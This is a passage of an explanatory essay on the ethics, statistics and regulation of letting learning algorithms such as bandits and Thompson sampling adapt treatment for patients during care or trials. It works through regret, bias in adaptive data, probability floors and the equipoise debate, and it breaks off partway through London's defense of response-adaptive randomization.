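# Ethical and regulatory obstacles to online experimentation with learning algorithms in clinical care

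## What it means for an algorithm to learn on patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have spent the past decade applying it to medicine, where it might help choose insulin doses, fluids for sepsis, ventilator settings or chemotherapy schedules. Nearly all of them train their algorithms on the records of past patients. In online experimentation, the algorithm instead tries treatments on patients during care or a trial and updates itself based on what happens to them. This raises questions that training on old records does not. Some patients will receive a treatment partly so that the algorithm can learn from it, and someone has to decide whether they must agree to this first. Regulators, who are used to authorizing finished products,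 also have to decide how to handle one that keeps changing.

### One week of insulin

Most people with type 1 diabetes inject insulin several times a day, a background dose plus a dose with each meal. The right amounts differ between people, and clinic visits are often too far apart to keep the doses adjusted. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Montreal of a phone app that revises the doses every week. A sensor records the participant's glucose and the app logs the injections. The algorithm uses the past seven days of data to compute new settings for the background and mealtime doses, and the participant follows or overrides the recommendation. Participants overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations. The next week's readings reflect the new doses, and the algorithm uses them to calculate again.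 A member of the clinical team had to approve a new dose before the participant saw it if the settings had moved more than 30% from the starting point or from the last change the team had approved. This happened 50 times, and the team approved every change without modification.

After 12 weeks, HbA1c (a blood measure that reflects average glucose over roughly three months) had fallen by 0.55 percentage points in the 42 people using the algorithm and by 0.14 points in the 42 using a plain dose calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true effect could be small. The time that participants' glucose spent in the target range did not differ between the groups. By the last week, the algorithm had raised both kinds of dose in 12 participants, lowered both in 11, and raised one while lowering the other in 19. No single instruction to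 raise or lower insulin would have suited all 42, which is the basic reason for wanting an algorithm to learn from each patient.

### Rules, rewards and exploration

The Montreal algorithm is Bayesian, meaning that it revises an estimate as data arrive. It is not reinforcement learning, but its weekly cycle has the same parts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard names for them. At each decision, the algorithm receives a *state*, which is the patient information it has on record at that moment. It selects an *action*, such as a dose. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and the patient moves to a new state. The *treatment rule* (called a "policy" in the technical literature) is the function that takes what is known about the patient and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Learning means changing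 the treatment rule to increase the expected total reward.

People have to write the algorithm's reward, which is harder than it sounds. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes PowerED, a program for patients who had visited an emergency department in pain and had recently misused opioids. Each week an algorithm chose one of three contacts for each patient: a brief recorded phone call, a longer recorded call, or 20 minutes with a live counselor. Its reward was a risk score from 1 (best) to 7, based on three questions about how the patient had used opioid pills. Anyone who reported taking no pills that week scored 1, however much pain they were in. That is a defensible choice for a program about opioid risk, but the algorithm will optimize whatever the score measures. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement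 Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where rewarding shorter stays also rewards sending people home too early.

PowerED ran on a *bandit algorithm*, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that scores each decision on its own. In symbols, a bandit algorithm estimates

Q(s, a) = E[R | S = s, A = a],

the expected reward R from taking action a in state s. Full reinforcement learning estimates the expected sum of the rewards over the whole course of treatment,

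Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ | S₁ = s, A₁ = a],

on the assumption that the algorithm follows a given treatment rule after the first action. The difference matters for insulin. A dose injected now may still be working when the next one falls due, and a method that scores each injection separately has no way to charge the first dose for trouble it causes later. Bandit algorithms have less to estimate, though, and so can learn from less data, which is a large advantage when every data point is a patient.

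*Exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn from the result, even though another looks better on present evidence. An algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best can get stuck on a mediocre one because of a few lucky early results. PowerED therefore began with an equal chance of each type of call and shifted the odds as patients' answers came in. It used LinUCB, which normally adds a bonus to each option's predicted result. The bonus grows with the uncertainty about that option, so neglected options get tried again. Thompson sampling, another common method, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

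A doctor who adjusts a dose also learns from the patient's response, but chooses each dose because it looks like the best one available. When an algorithm explores, it deliberately chooses other options at a known rate. In PowerED, the harm from exploring was a less useful phone call. With insulin, it could be a dangerous drop in blood sugar, and most of the ethical difficulty comes from this difference in harm.

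### Learning from records and learning during care

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, give the usual reason for avoiding exploration altogether, which is that nobody could justify the risk to patients outside a formal trial. Researchers instead use *offline* reinforcement learning, which works out a better treatment rule from a fixed set of past records. They can also train an algorithm on a model of patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes an algorithm that learned an insulin rule by interacting with a patient model, so the bad doses it tried while learning went to the model and not to people. The researchers then tested the system on 16 people with type 2 diabetes, whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison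 group, so some of that fall may have come from other parts of the patients' care.

Offline learning usually produces a *locked algorithm*, whose parameters the maker fixes before use, so that the same input always gives the same output. The parameters of an *adaptive algorithm* keep changing with data gathered during use. A locked algorithm can still give different patients different doses and respond closely to a patient's latest readings, but it will respond to the same readings in the same way next year.

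Locking an algorithm before deployment works well in some fields. Gazi and colleagues describe a program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo after its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then froze it. The simulator was extremely accurate, crashes in it hurt nobody, and the game stayed much the same from one race to the next. Health care has none of these advantages. Patients in a new clinic differ from those in the old records, and Gazi and colleagues stress that technology and society can change enough within a few years to alter how people respond to an intervention, or even which variables are worth measuring. An algorithm that learns online can correct for these differences, but it does so by experimenting with real people's treatment.

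### Three kinds of change

"The algorithm keeps learning" can describe three quite different arrangements, and ethics and law have reason to treat them differently.

The Montreal app *tunes to one patient*. It uses one person's data to adjust that same person's doses, so the patient who bears the risk of a bad adjustment also stands to benefit from what the app learns. Clinicians have always done something similar when they titrate a drug. Whether the algorithm is locked or adaptive can depend on whether its maker defines the dose settings as part of the algorithm or as its output. If they are part of it, the algorithm changes every week. If they are its output, the procedure that turns seven days of readings into a dose may never change, and a regulator could examine it once.

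Pooling data across patients separates the people who bear the risks of an algorithm's learning from the people who benefit. PowerED based each week's choice on the patient's own earlier answers and everyone else's, over 2,439 weekly interactions with 228 patients. It chose a live counselor 33.5% of the time in the first five weeks of the program and 16.4% of the time after week 125. Two patients with the same history, enrolled two years apart, could therefore expect different care, and data from people enrolled early mostly helped people enrolled late. Pooling also means that the treatment rule an ethics committee reviewed in January will have changed by June without anyone deciding to change it.

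*Periodic release of new versions by the maker* puts a human decision back into the process. Gazi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which an algorithm runs, people analyze the collected data, and they then deploy a revised algorithm. The new data affect no one's treatment until the release, and if each version is locked, no patient needs to receive an exploratory action. The remaining question is mainly a legal one, whether the maker needs new permission for each release. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, which list allowed changes in advance, are one answer.

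A single product can do all of this. PowerED both tuned and pooled, and its developers could also issue a second version.

### The algorithm as the treatment, and the algorithm that assigns it

A learning algorithm can also be either the treatment a trial studies or the method the trial uses to assign treatments, and the mathematics can be identical in both cases. In PowerED the algorithm was the treatment. The researchers randomized patients with equal probability to the program or to enhanced usual care, and they kept those odds fixed. The algorithm chose among the types of call only for patients in the program. Comparing the two groups at the end shows whether having such an algorithm is better than not having one.

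The same bandit algorithm could instead decide which arm of a trial each new patient enters. In a trial comparing drug A with drug B, for example, the chance of getting A could rise as A's results come in better, a design called *response-adaptive randomization*. The algorithm is then a tool for running the trial. Investigators discard it when the trial ends, and the finding is about the drugs. The ethical question for PowerED is whether it is acceptable for software to choose a patient's care and learn from the choice, while for the drug trial it is whether it is acceptable to assign a patient to drug B after the trial's own algorithm has begun to favor A.

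### How rare live learning is

Very few algorithms of either sort have reached patients. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies of reinforcement learning for individualized treatment, published from 2014 to 2024. Going by the review's descriptions, two of them treated patients prospectively: PowerED, and a proof-of-concept trial of insulin dosing for high-fat meals and exercise by the same Montreal group as the weekly app. That count is approximate, and the review's search left out engineering databases and preprints.

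The wording of this literature can hide how little of the research involves live patients. Frommeyer and colleagues write that one sepsis model "achieved a 97.81% survival rate" on MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive-care records. The figure is an estimate of the share of these patients who would have survived had clinicians followed the model. Zhao argues that retrospective work goes wrong when researchers describe such estimates as clinical improvement.

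Frost and colleagues' newer, narrower count covers 50 offline reinforcement learning studies in health care from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment, and three had tested their models in a prospective human trial. Even those three started from rules learned on records, so the count measures how rarely researchers test a finished rule on patients, which is less demanding than letting a rule learn while treating them.

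The pattern holds for the newer AI agents, which are built on large language models, work through several steps and call on tools or memory. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 studies from a search that closed in October 2025. It classes 103 as benchmark tests, 38 as simulations, 30 as tests on past clinical data, six as pilot deployments and six as prospective studies. These agents mostly do other jobs, such as diagnosis and paperwork, and a prospective study of one need not involve any learning from patients. Still, the figures show that evaluation in medical AI tends to stop before pilot deployment or prospective study.

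Algorithms learn on patients during live use mostly where a mistake would do little harm. Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials in which reinforcement learning personalized health prompts and similar support in daily life. Zhao notes that researchers can rapidly randomize phone interventions in a way that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

### The order of the obstacles

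A developer who wants an algorithm to learn on patients must first work out how many of them will receive the worse treatment before the algorithm has learned which one that is, and whether data collected while the rule for assigning treatments is changing can support a conclusion. The developer must also consider what each of those patients is owed. Once the algorithm favors one treatment, there may no longer be equipoise, the real uncertainty among experts that normally justifies assigning people to either. The ethics committee, which must approve research on people, will want to know whether continued learning counts as research or as care, and what patients must be told about it. Regulators may have to permit the test and, if the product works, decide separately whether it may keep changing once in use.

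At each of these steps, the developer will need evidence gathered without altering anyone's treatment. Zhao's sequence begins with replaying past records and using simulators, which are computer models of patients. The developer then checks the algorithm on data from elsewhere and runs it silently, on live patient data but without its output affecting care. After that, clinicians use it as an aid in a limited way, and the last step is a controlled trial.

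## How many patients learning exposes, and what the data can then show

### Two hundred patients

Suppose 200 patients are about to enroll in a trial of two treatments for the same condition. Treatment A succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment B in 60%, but nobody knows that yet. A conventional trial assigns each patient to A or B with equal probability, so about 100 patients get A. Each of them would have had a 20-point better chance of success on B, so the trial leads to about 20 avoidable failures on average.

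Learning during the trial can lower that number. In the simplest method, explore-then-commit, investigators try each treatment on 25 patients and then give the other 150 whichever did better, flipping a coin if there is a tie. The 25 patients who get A during exploration account for 5 avoidable failures. There is also about an 8% chance that A comes out ahead by luck and all 150 remaining patients get the worse treatment, causing 30 more avoidable failures. That risk adds a little over 2 expected failures, for a total of about 7.

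The technical name for this cost is *regret*. As Gazi and colleagues define it, regret over T decisions is

Regret(T) = E_best[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] − E_alg[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

the expected total reward under the best possible treatment rule minus the expected total under the learning algorithm. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, regret in this example is 0.2 times the expected number of patients who get A. Nobody can observe it in a real trial, because calculating it requires knowing which treatment is best. It is also an average, and a low average can hide bad cases. In the unlucky 8% of explore-then-commit trials, 35 patients fail avoidably, far more than the 20 under a coin flip.

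The table repeats the calculation for other lengths of exploration. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two success rates when the trial ends.

| Patients tried on each treatment first | Chance of committing to A | Expected avoidable failures | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 8.7 | ±31 |
| 25 | 8% | 7.3 | ±21 |
| 50 | 2% | 10.4 | ±16 |
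| 100 (coin flip throughout) | none | 20 | ±14 |

Exploring on 25 patients per treatment leads to about 13 fewer failures than the coin flip, but the margin of error is about 1.5 times as wide. Precision depends mostly on the smaller group, so 150 extra patients on B add little when only 25 got A. The true difference of 20 points is 2.9 standard errors in the coin-flip trial and 1.9 in the other, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. About half the time, the trial with fewer failures will therefore be unable to establish that B is better, which patients outside the trial need to know.

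Adaptive designs do not always lose this much power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 studies and highlighted two simulations with opposite results. In a simulated trial of 116 participants, an allocation rule called the Gittins index gave 87.9% of them the better treatment, but power was 23.7%, against 90.0% with equal randomization. In a simulated trial of 600, a less aggressive rule that also used patients' characteristics gave 58.4% the better treatment and raised power from 74.2% to 85.0%. That comparison changed the method of analysis as well as the allocation, so the allocation rule may not account for all of the gain.

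### Thompson sampling, step by step

Unlike explore-then-commit, which switches once, Thompson sampling shifts the odds of assigning each treatment a little after each result. It starts from a *prior* for each treatment, a probability distribution over its possible success rates. A common prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

After each result, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update its distribution for that treatment's success rate. When outcomes are either success or failure, a flat prior becomes a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution after s successes and f failures. Suppose 10 patients have had each treatment, with 4 successes on A and 6 on B. The distributions are then Beta(5, 7) for A, with a mean of about 42%, and Beta(7, 5) for B, with a mean of about 58%, and they still overlap a good deal.

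The algorithm then calculates the probability that each treatment is best, here 80% for B and 20% for A, and assigns the next patient with those probabilities. That patient's result updates the distribution for the treatment they received, and the cycle repeats. In practice, software estimates the probabilities by repeatedly drawing a random value from each distribution and counting how often each treatment comes out best. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model in which the expected result also depends on the patient's characteristics, so two people who enroll on the same day can have different probabilities of receiving each treatment.

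Exploration tapers off on its own under this scheme. Early on, when the distributions overlap, the algorithm tries both treatments often. If B keeps doing better, the probability of assigning A falls to 5%, then 1%, then almost zero. This is good for the patients in the trial, but the trial then gains very little new information about A.

### Probability floors and their price

Investigators can keep assignment probabilities from falling too low by setting a *probability floor*. If a treatment's chance of assignment drops below the floor, the software raises it to the floor. Kanrar and colleagues tested the effect of the floor in 1,000 simulated trials of 200 patients, with a placebo and three doses. They updated the confidence interval for each dose's effect throughout the trial and counted a miss if it excluded the true effect at any point from the 80th patient onward. The target miss rate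 was about 1.7% per dose. Thompson sampling with a floor of 0.5% had miss rates of 51%, 65% and 61% for the three doses. With a floor of 10%, the rates were 1%, 2% and 1%.

Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure*, proved that if the probability of assigning the worse treatment settles at some value q above zero, the share of patients who get it also settles at q, and their number grows in proportion to the trial. With a 10% floor, a program that treats 10,000 people will give A to at least 1,000 or so and can expect 200 avoidable failures. It will keep assigning A long after the data clearly show that A is worse. Whether investigators may continue to do so is a question of equipoise.

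A rule that always assigns the treatment with the higher average so far soon settles on one treatment, so it doesn't keep assigning patients to the other just to explore. But a few unlucky results can make it abandon the better treatment. The rule also makes the next assignment predictable, and Kundu and colleagues warn that an investigator who can guess it may, knowingly or not, change who enrolls and when. They suggest reducing the randomness as information accumulates, while keeping a small amount of forced exploration that never quite stops. The number of patients on the worse treatment then still grows without limit, but their share of the total shrinks toward zero, and the algorithm identifies the better treatment with probability one.

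### Why the averages run low

Adaptive data also mislead anyone who analyzes them as though a coin had assigned the treatments. Suppose a treatment works half the time. A doctor gives it to one patient, and to a second only if the first does well. Half the time the first patient fails and the doctor stops, with an observed success rate of 0. A quarter of the time the first succeeds and the second fails, for a rate of 0.5. In the remaining quarter both succeed, and the rate is 1. The average observed rate is therefore

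½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375,

although the true rate is 0.5. Nobody recorded anything wrongly. A lucky start brings in a second patient whose result tends to pull the average back toward the truth, whereas an unlucky start freezes the average at zero.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens quite generally. If a rule favors treatments that have done well so far, then every treatment's observed average is too low on average, including the best one's. (With more than two treatments, the proof needs a further condition on how the rule chooses among the others.) They worked out a case with three patients, in which one patient gets each treatment and the third gets whichever did better, with ties going to treatment 1. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the errors are

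bias₁ = −½ p₁(1 − p₁)p₂ and bias₂ = −½ p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁).

If A is treatment 1 with a true rate of 40% and B is treatment 2 with a true rate of 60%, both averages come out 7.2 points low. The gap between them is still correct, but only because these rates happen to produce equal errors. If A's true rate were 20%, its average would be 4.8 points low and B's would be 9.6 points low, so a true gap of 40 points would appear to be about 35.

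Three patients is an extreme case, and the bias shrinks as the groups grow. In the trial that explores on 25 patients each and then commits, both averages are less than one point too low, which is small next to a margin of error of 21. The bias matters more when treatments are equally good. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) analyzes UCB1, a standard bandit rule with the same kind of uncertainty bonus as LinUCB, which the opioid program PowerED used. When two treatments tie for best, the bias is comparable in size to the standard error, and the ratio of bias to standard error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of patients. Going from 200 patients to two million would cut that ratio by about 40%. One-sided significance tests then produce too many or too few false positives, depending on the direction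 of the test, though the errors largely cancel in two-sided tests. Rules that explore more reduce the bias but increase regret.

The net error can also be positive. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the reported average may be too high if investigators use the same results to decide when to stop a trial and which treatment to report. Readers of an adaptive trial therefore cannot assume that its estimates are conservative.

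Statisticians have mostly checked whether adaptive trials can detect a difference, and much less often whether they estimate its size correctly. Doctors need to know the size to weigh a benefit against side effects. Song and colleagues reviewed 36 studies. Only eight of the 35 for which bias was relevant measured it, whereas 26 of the 32 for which power was relevant reported it.

### Correcting with the assignment probabilities

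The usual repair is *inverse-probability weighting*. The algorithm knows the probability with which it assigned each treatment, so the analyst can count each result in inverse proportion to that probability. For n patients, the estimated average outcome on treatment a is

(1/n) × the sum of Yᵢ / pᵢ(a) over the patients who received a,

where Yᵢ is patient i's outcome and pᵢ(a) is the probability, at that moment, of giving that patient treatment a. A patient who had a 10% chance of the treatment stands in for ten people in the same position, nine of whom did not get it.

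Weighting cannot correct the estimate in the two-patient example, because the doctor never gives the treatment again after a failure. The probability of treatment is then zero, so there are no outcomes to weight. Suppose instead that the second patient gets the treatment with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The plain average is still too low, at 0.40, but the weighted estimate averages exactly 0.5.

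Weighting each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the assigned treatment gives estimates that are right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be absurd. Suppose the first patient does not recover, and the second recovers after getting a treatment that had a 10% chance of being assigned. The estimated success rate is then (0 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5, or 500%. A higher floor on the assignment probabilities limits how large the weights can get, which is the main statistical reason to have one.

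Kanrar and colleagues use a steadier version of the weighted estimate. They first fit a model that predicts each patient's outcome on each treatment, then apply the weights only to the model's errors. When the predictions are good, the errors are small, so a large weight distorts the estimate less. If the model is poor, the known assignment probabilities still correct the estimate, provided that each treatment keeps enough patients. For trials like their simulated ones, they recommend randomizing the first 24 to 40 patients equally, then keeping each treatment's assignment probability above a floor of 5% or 10%.

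This works only if the algorithm assigns treatments at random and the software records the probability of each assignment. As Wang and colleagues point out, the method works with Thompson sampling but not with UCB1, which always picks the top-scoring treatment, giving the others a probability of zero. A developer therefore has to consider the final analysis when choosing the algorithm, before the first patient enrolls.

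### Changing patients and shared data

Changes in patients over time can also bias the comparison. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both succeed in 40% of patients in winter and 60% in summer, when patients are healthier. The trial assigns its 100 winter patients evenly. By chance B looks a little better, so the algorithm gives B to 90 of the 100 summer patients. A then has 26 successes in 60 patients, or 43%, and B has 74 in 140, or 53%. B appears about ten percentage points better only because a larger share of its patients came in summer.

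Comparing patients within each season removes the error in this case because everyone in a season had the same odds, but real drift rarely divides so clearly into periods. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (2025), a practical guide, recommends starting with an adequate period of equal randomization and then limiting how far the odds can move. It also warns that response-adaptive randomization can do worse than fixed odds in bad cases even if it does better on average, because the odds may take time to recover from a random fluctuation.

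The treatment's effect may change during the trial, for instance because sicker patients enroll later. There is then no single true effect to estimate. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) explains that the average effect depends on which patients the analysis includes, and that even the speed of recruitment can change it. If the purpose is to guide treatment in the near future, an average over the most recent patients may be more useful than one over all patients.

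An algorithm can also go wrong when rewards depend on a hidden condition that changes over time. Jin, Hung and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits*. An ordinary bandit algorithm averages over the conditions and may settle on an option that is mediocre in all of them. Their method tries several options at about the same time and uses the pattern of results to infer the current condition. They tested it only on synthetic data, in a setting closer to online advertising than to medicine.

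Pooling data across patients, as PowerED did, also violates the assumption in ordinary margin-of-error formulas that patients are independent. The 50th patient's treatment depends on how the first 49 did, so a run of good luck among early enrollees affects everyone after them. Gazi and colleagues describe work showing that valid inference is still possible if the assignment probabilities change smoothly with the data, but the variance is larger than it would be with independent patients. If the algorithm's model of outcomes is also wrong, as it usually is to some degree, the assignment probabilities under Thompson sampling with pooling may never settle, however many people take part. LinUCB can have the same problem even without pooling, according to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026). Two runs of the same trial on the same kind of patients could then end with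 different treatment rules.

### Why a clinic is harder than a website

Websites commonly use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements. The result, a click or no click, arrives in seconds, a site may have millions of visitors, and a poor headline does almost no harm.

Medical outcomes may take months to appear. Suppose the 200-patient trial enrolls 20 people a month and success takes six months to judge. The results for the first 50 patients are complete after eight and a half months, when 170 people have enrolled. If investigators assign treatments by coin flip until then, about 85 of the 170 get A, and the expected number of avoidable failures is about 17. The trial then prevents only two or three failures compared with a conventional trial, instead of 13. Pausing enrollment for six months would restore the benefit, but people would have to wait for treatment. The problem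 is worse in cancer trials. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (Chiaruttini, Pin and Villar, 2025) models a trial that enrolls about 18 patients a month, with cancer that progresses after a median of 10 months on the standard treatment. About 180 more people enroll before half of the first month's patients have an outcome.

When an outcome takes a long time to appear, developers can reward the algorithm for an early sign that predicts it, but the algorithm may then improve the sign without improving the outcome. A treatment may also change how the patient responds to the next one. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, modeled apps that recommend a daily activity, where each request can tire the patient or help form a habit. On synthetic patients, their algorithm, which plans for these later effects, had an average regret in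 the worst cases of a half to a third of the next-best method's, though simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient. The model assumes that the app can observe a patient's capacity to engage every day with no missing data, which is hard to achieve with patients who are losing interest.

Clinical trials also have few patients. Guarantees about regret usually describe long-run performance, and Gazi and colleagues note that algorithms with these guarantees can still perform very poorly at the start. A website can tolerate poor results for its first thousand visitors, but many trials never enroll a thousand people. Kanrar and colleagues concede that their method may not suit dose-finding studies with smaller samples, because its confidence intervals become reliable only after a long initial period.

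Rare harms are especially hard to detect. If a treatment causes a serious reaction with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial of 300 patients without a single reaction can therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. Adaptive allocation raises the limit for whichever treatment the algorithm disfavors, because fewer patients receive it. If only 25 patients received A and none had a reaction, the rate could still be as high as 11%. The favored treatment can also have undetected harms. If B caused a fatal reaction in one patient in 500, a trial that gave B to all 200 patients would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no deaths, and the data on deaths would then not lead the algorithm to assign fewer patients to B.

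### Designs that count safety, or adapt late

Some recent designs use more common side effects to guide the algorithm. Kanrar and colleagues run two Thompson samplers side by side, one for efficacy and one for safety, and combine each pair of draws as w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety. The treatment with the highest combined score wins that draw. In their simulations, Thompson sampling on efficacy alone had a worse safety record than equal randomization. The combined version had the best safety record of the three but was somewhat less effective.

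They also replayed a real trial of a drug for alopecia areata, an autoimmune form of hair loss, with 654 participants, a placebo and five doses. Sampling on efficacy alone favored the highest dose, which was the most effective but also did the most harm to patients' lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The combined version leaned slightly toward the third and fourth doses, and the third later won approval. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Whenever the algorithm picked a dose that a participant had not received, the researchers filled in the outcome from a statistical model. Equal randomization was still the best at identifying the most effective dose. The weight w also depends on a human judgment about how much harm to lymphocytes is acceptable for a given amount of hair regrowth, and the replay set it at one half.

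Chiaruttini and colleagues also use safety data, but they do so because it arrives early. Their design, SAFER, is for trials that ask whether a new cancer treatment is no worse than the standard one and easier to tolerate. It assigns patients to the two treatments with equal odds for the first three months, then updates the odds every three months according to how long patients on each treatment go before reducing the dose or stopping. A better-tolerated drug could still be less effective, so the design limits the shift according to the strength of the efficacy evidence. If the odds based on tolerability alone would send 80% of patients to the new treatment, and the efficacy evidence is halfway between neutral and overwhelming, the simplest version sends 65%. If that evidence is neutral or unfavorable, the odds return to 50:50.

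The simulations were modeled on CAPP-IT, a trial of whether vitamin B6 would let cancer patients stay on full doses of the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. CAPP-IT closed early with 106 patients. Median time to progression was 7.4 months with the vitamin and 9.9 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance but that tolerability data alone would not have shown. The simulated trial needed 881 patients. When tolerability was unrelated to efficacy, adapting allocation to tolerability alone with an 80% target cut power from 80% to about 66%. SAFER recovered much of the lost power by staying closer to 50:50 in those cases. The benefit to patients was modest. With the largest difference in tolerability, equal randomization gave about 1.05 adverse events per patient-year, and the adaptive designs brought this below 1 when tolerability and efficacy were strongly linked.

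Other designs use more outcomes. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) combines the time before cancer progresses, tumor response and toxicity. Its simulations include realistic delays, with patients arriving at random times and the allocation rule using only the progression data that would exist by then.

Some recent proposals assign patients with equal probability throughout a first stage and adapt only afterward. *Two-Stage Randomization with a Learned Balancing Score* (2026) uses the first-stage results to learn which patient characteristics predict the outcome, then uses that knowledge to guide assignment in the second stage. The aim is to make the comparison more precise, not to give more people the better treatment. The final estimate uses only second-stage patients. This separates the data used to adapt assignment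 from the data used to draw the conclusion, but the first group's results do not count directly toward the answer.

*A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (2026) also starts with a 50:50 stage, then enrolls more patients from one subgroup if early results suggest that this will make an effect easier to detect. Its estimate uses data from both stages and gives the average effect in the mix of patients the design selected, which may differ from the mix a clinic sees.

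## Whether an algorithm that already favors one treatment may assign patients

Doctors owe patients the treatment they believe is best for them, and a doctor who assigns treatments at random seems to break that duty. The usual defense is equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1974 the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that doctors may randomize when they are themselves uncertain, because they then do not knowingly put anyone at a disadvantage. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman replied in 1987 that the individual doctor need not be uncertain. Under his version, *clinical equipoise*, it is enough that expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better for this kind of patient.

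Individual equipoise, the requirement that each doctor be personally uncertain which treatment is better, would prevent some trials that could settle disputes among doctors. London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, gives the example of high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for end-stage breast cancer. Many doctors were convinced that it beat standard chemotherapy, and others thought it more likely to harm than help, so under this requirement none of them could have joined a trial comparing the two. The requirement would also end most trials after a handful of results, since even weak evidence tips an evenly balanced belief. Yet it would allow pointless trials, because a doctor with solid proof that two drugs are equivalent favors neither.

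A learning algorithm makes the problem harder to avoid because the software in an adaptive trial has to keep a running tally of which treatment is ahead, which doctors in a conventional trial usually don't have. In the earlier example, after ten patients on each treatment, Thompson sampling put the probability that B was better at 80%, but the next patient would still have had a 20% chance of getting A. A doctor with the same belief would have trouble explaining why every fifth patient got A.

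### The case for shifting the odds

Defenders of response-adaptive randomization answer that some patients get the worse treatment in any trial of two unequal treatments, and that shifting the odds toward the one that seems to be working better reduces how many do. Villar (2023) traces the idea to a 1933 proposal by Thompson, for whom Thompson sampling is named. In the 200-patient example, a coin flip puts about 100 people on the worse treatment, while trying each treatment on 25 people before committing to one puts about 37 on it. Someone choosing between these two trials with no other information should prefer the second.

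Critics say that this is a half measure. London quotes the clinical researcher Scott Saxman, who objects that the trial keeps assigning patients to a treatment that looks increasingly likely to be inferior. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Sim, 2019) cites the statistician Richard Royall, who argued that a doctor with enough evidence to reduce the chance of assigning B should give the next patient A "not just with high probability, but with certainty." Defenders therefore need to explain why evidence can be strong enough to change the odds of assignment but too weak to stop the trial. In practice they often point to a threshold chosen in advance. This provides a rule, but someone still has to justify the choice of threshold.

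Saxman also objects that people who enroll early bear more of the risk than people who enroll late. They cannot all avoid it by waiting, because somebody has to go first and the sickest cannot wait. The statistician Christopher Palmer replied that medicine always treats tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when people fall ill, whereas investigators decide how a trial distributes its risks. Saxman's objection seems weaker than the others. The first participants in an adaptive trial have even odds of getting either treatment, just as they would in a conventional trial, and holding later participants to even odds would not help them. They have a real complaint only if the adaptive design makes the trial longer or less conclusive, because they would then have taken the risk for a poorer answer.

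An adaptive trial can take longer than a conventional one, and the delay can harm patients outside the trial. Suppose again that A succeeds in 40% of patients and B in 60%. A trial that gave A to only a fifth of its participants would need about 313 people to match the precision of a 200-person coin-flip trial. Only about 63 of them would get A, so there would be 12 or 13 avoidable failures instead of 20. But at 20 enrollments a month, the trial would take nearly 16 months instead of 10. If doctors elsewhere use A and B equally until the results come out and then all switch to B, each month of delay causes one avoidable failure for every ten patients they treat per month. Once they treat more than about 13 patients a month, the adaptive trial leads to more failures overall than the conventional one. Sim notes that some adaptive trials need so many extra participants that more people get the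 worse treatment than in a conventional trial.

Sim describes the dispute using the statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz's distinction between individual and collective ethics. *Individual ethics* requires the best available treatment for each patient at the moment of treatment, while *collective ethics* aims for the greatest total benefit. Sim argues that adaptive randomization is collective, though people often present it as a concession to individual ethics, because the justification for giving one person the apparently worse treatment is that most other people get the better one. If total benefit is the aim, the patients waiting for the result count too, and they usually far outnumber the participants.

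### London's defense

London thinks the critics misunderstand the odds because they imagine the trial as a single doctor whose beliefs shift with each result. Many defenders encourage this by describing the odds as the trial's current opinion. London instead asks which treatments are admissible for a given patient. A treatment is admissible if at least one community of informed experts would recommend it for that patient.

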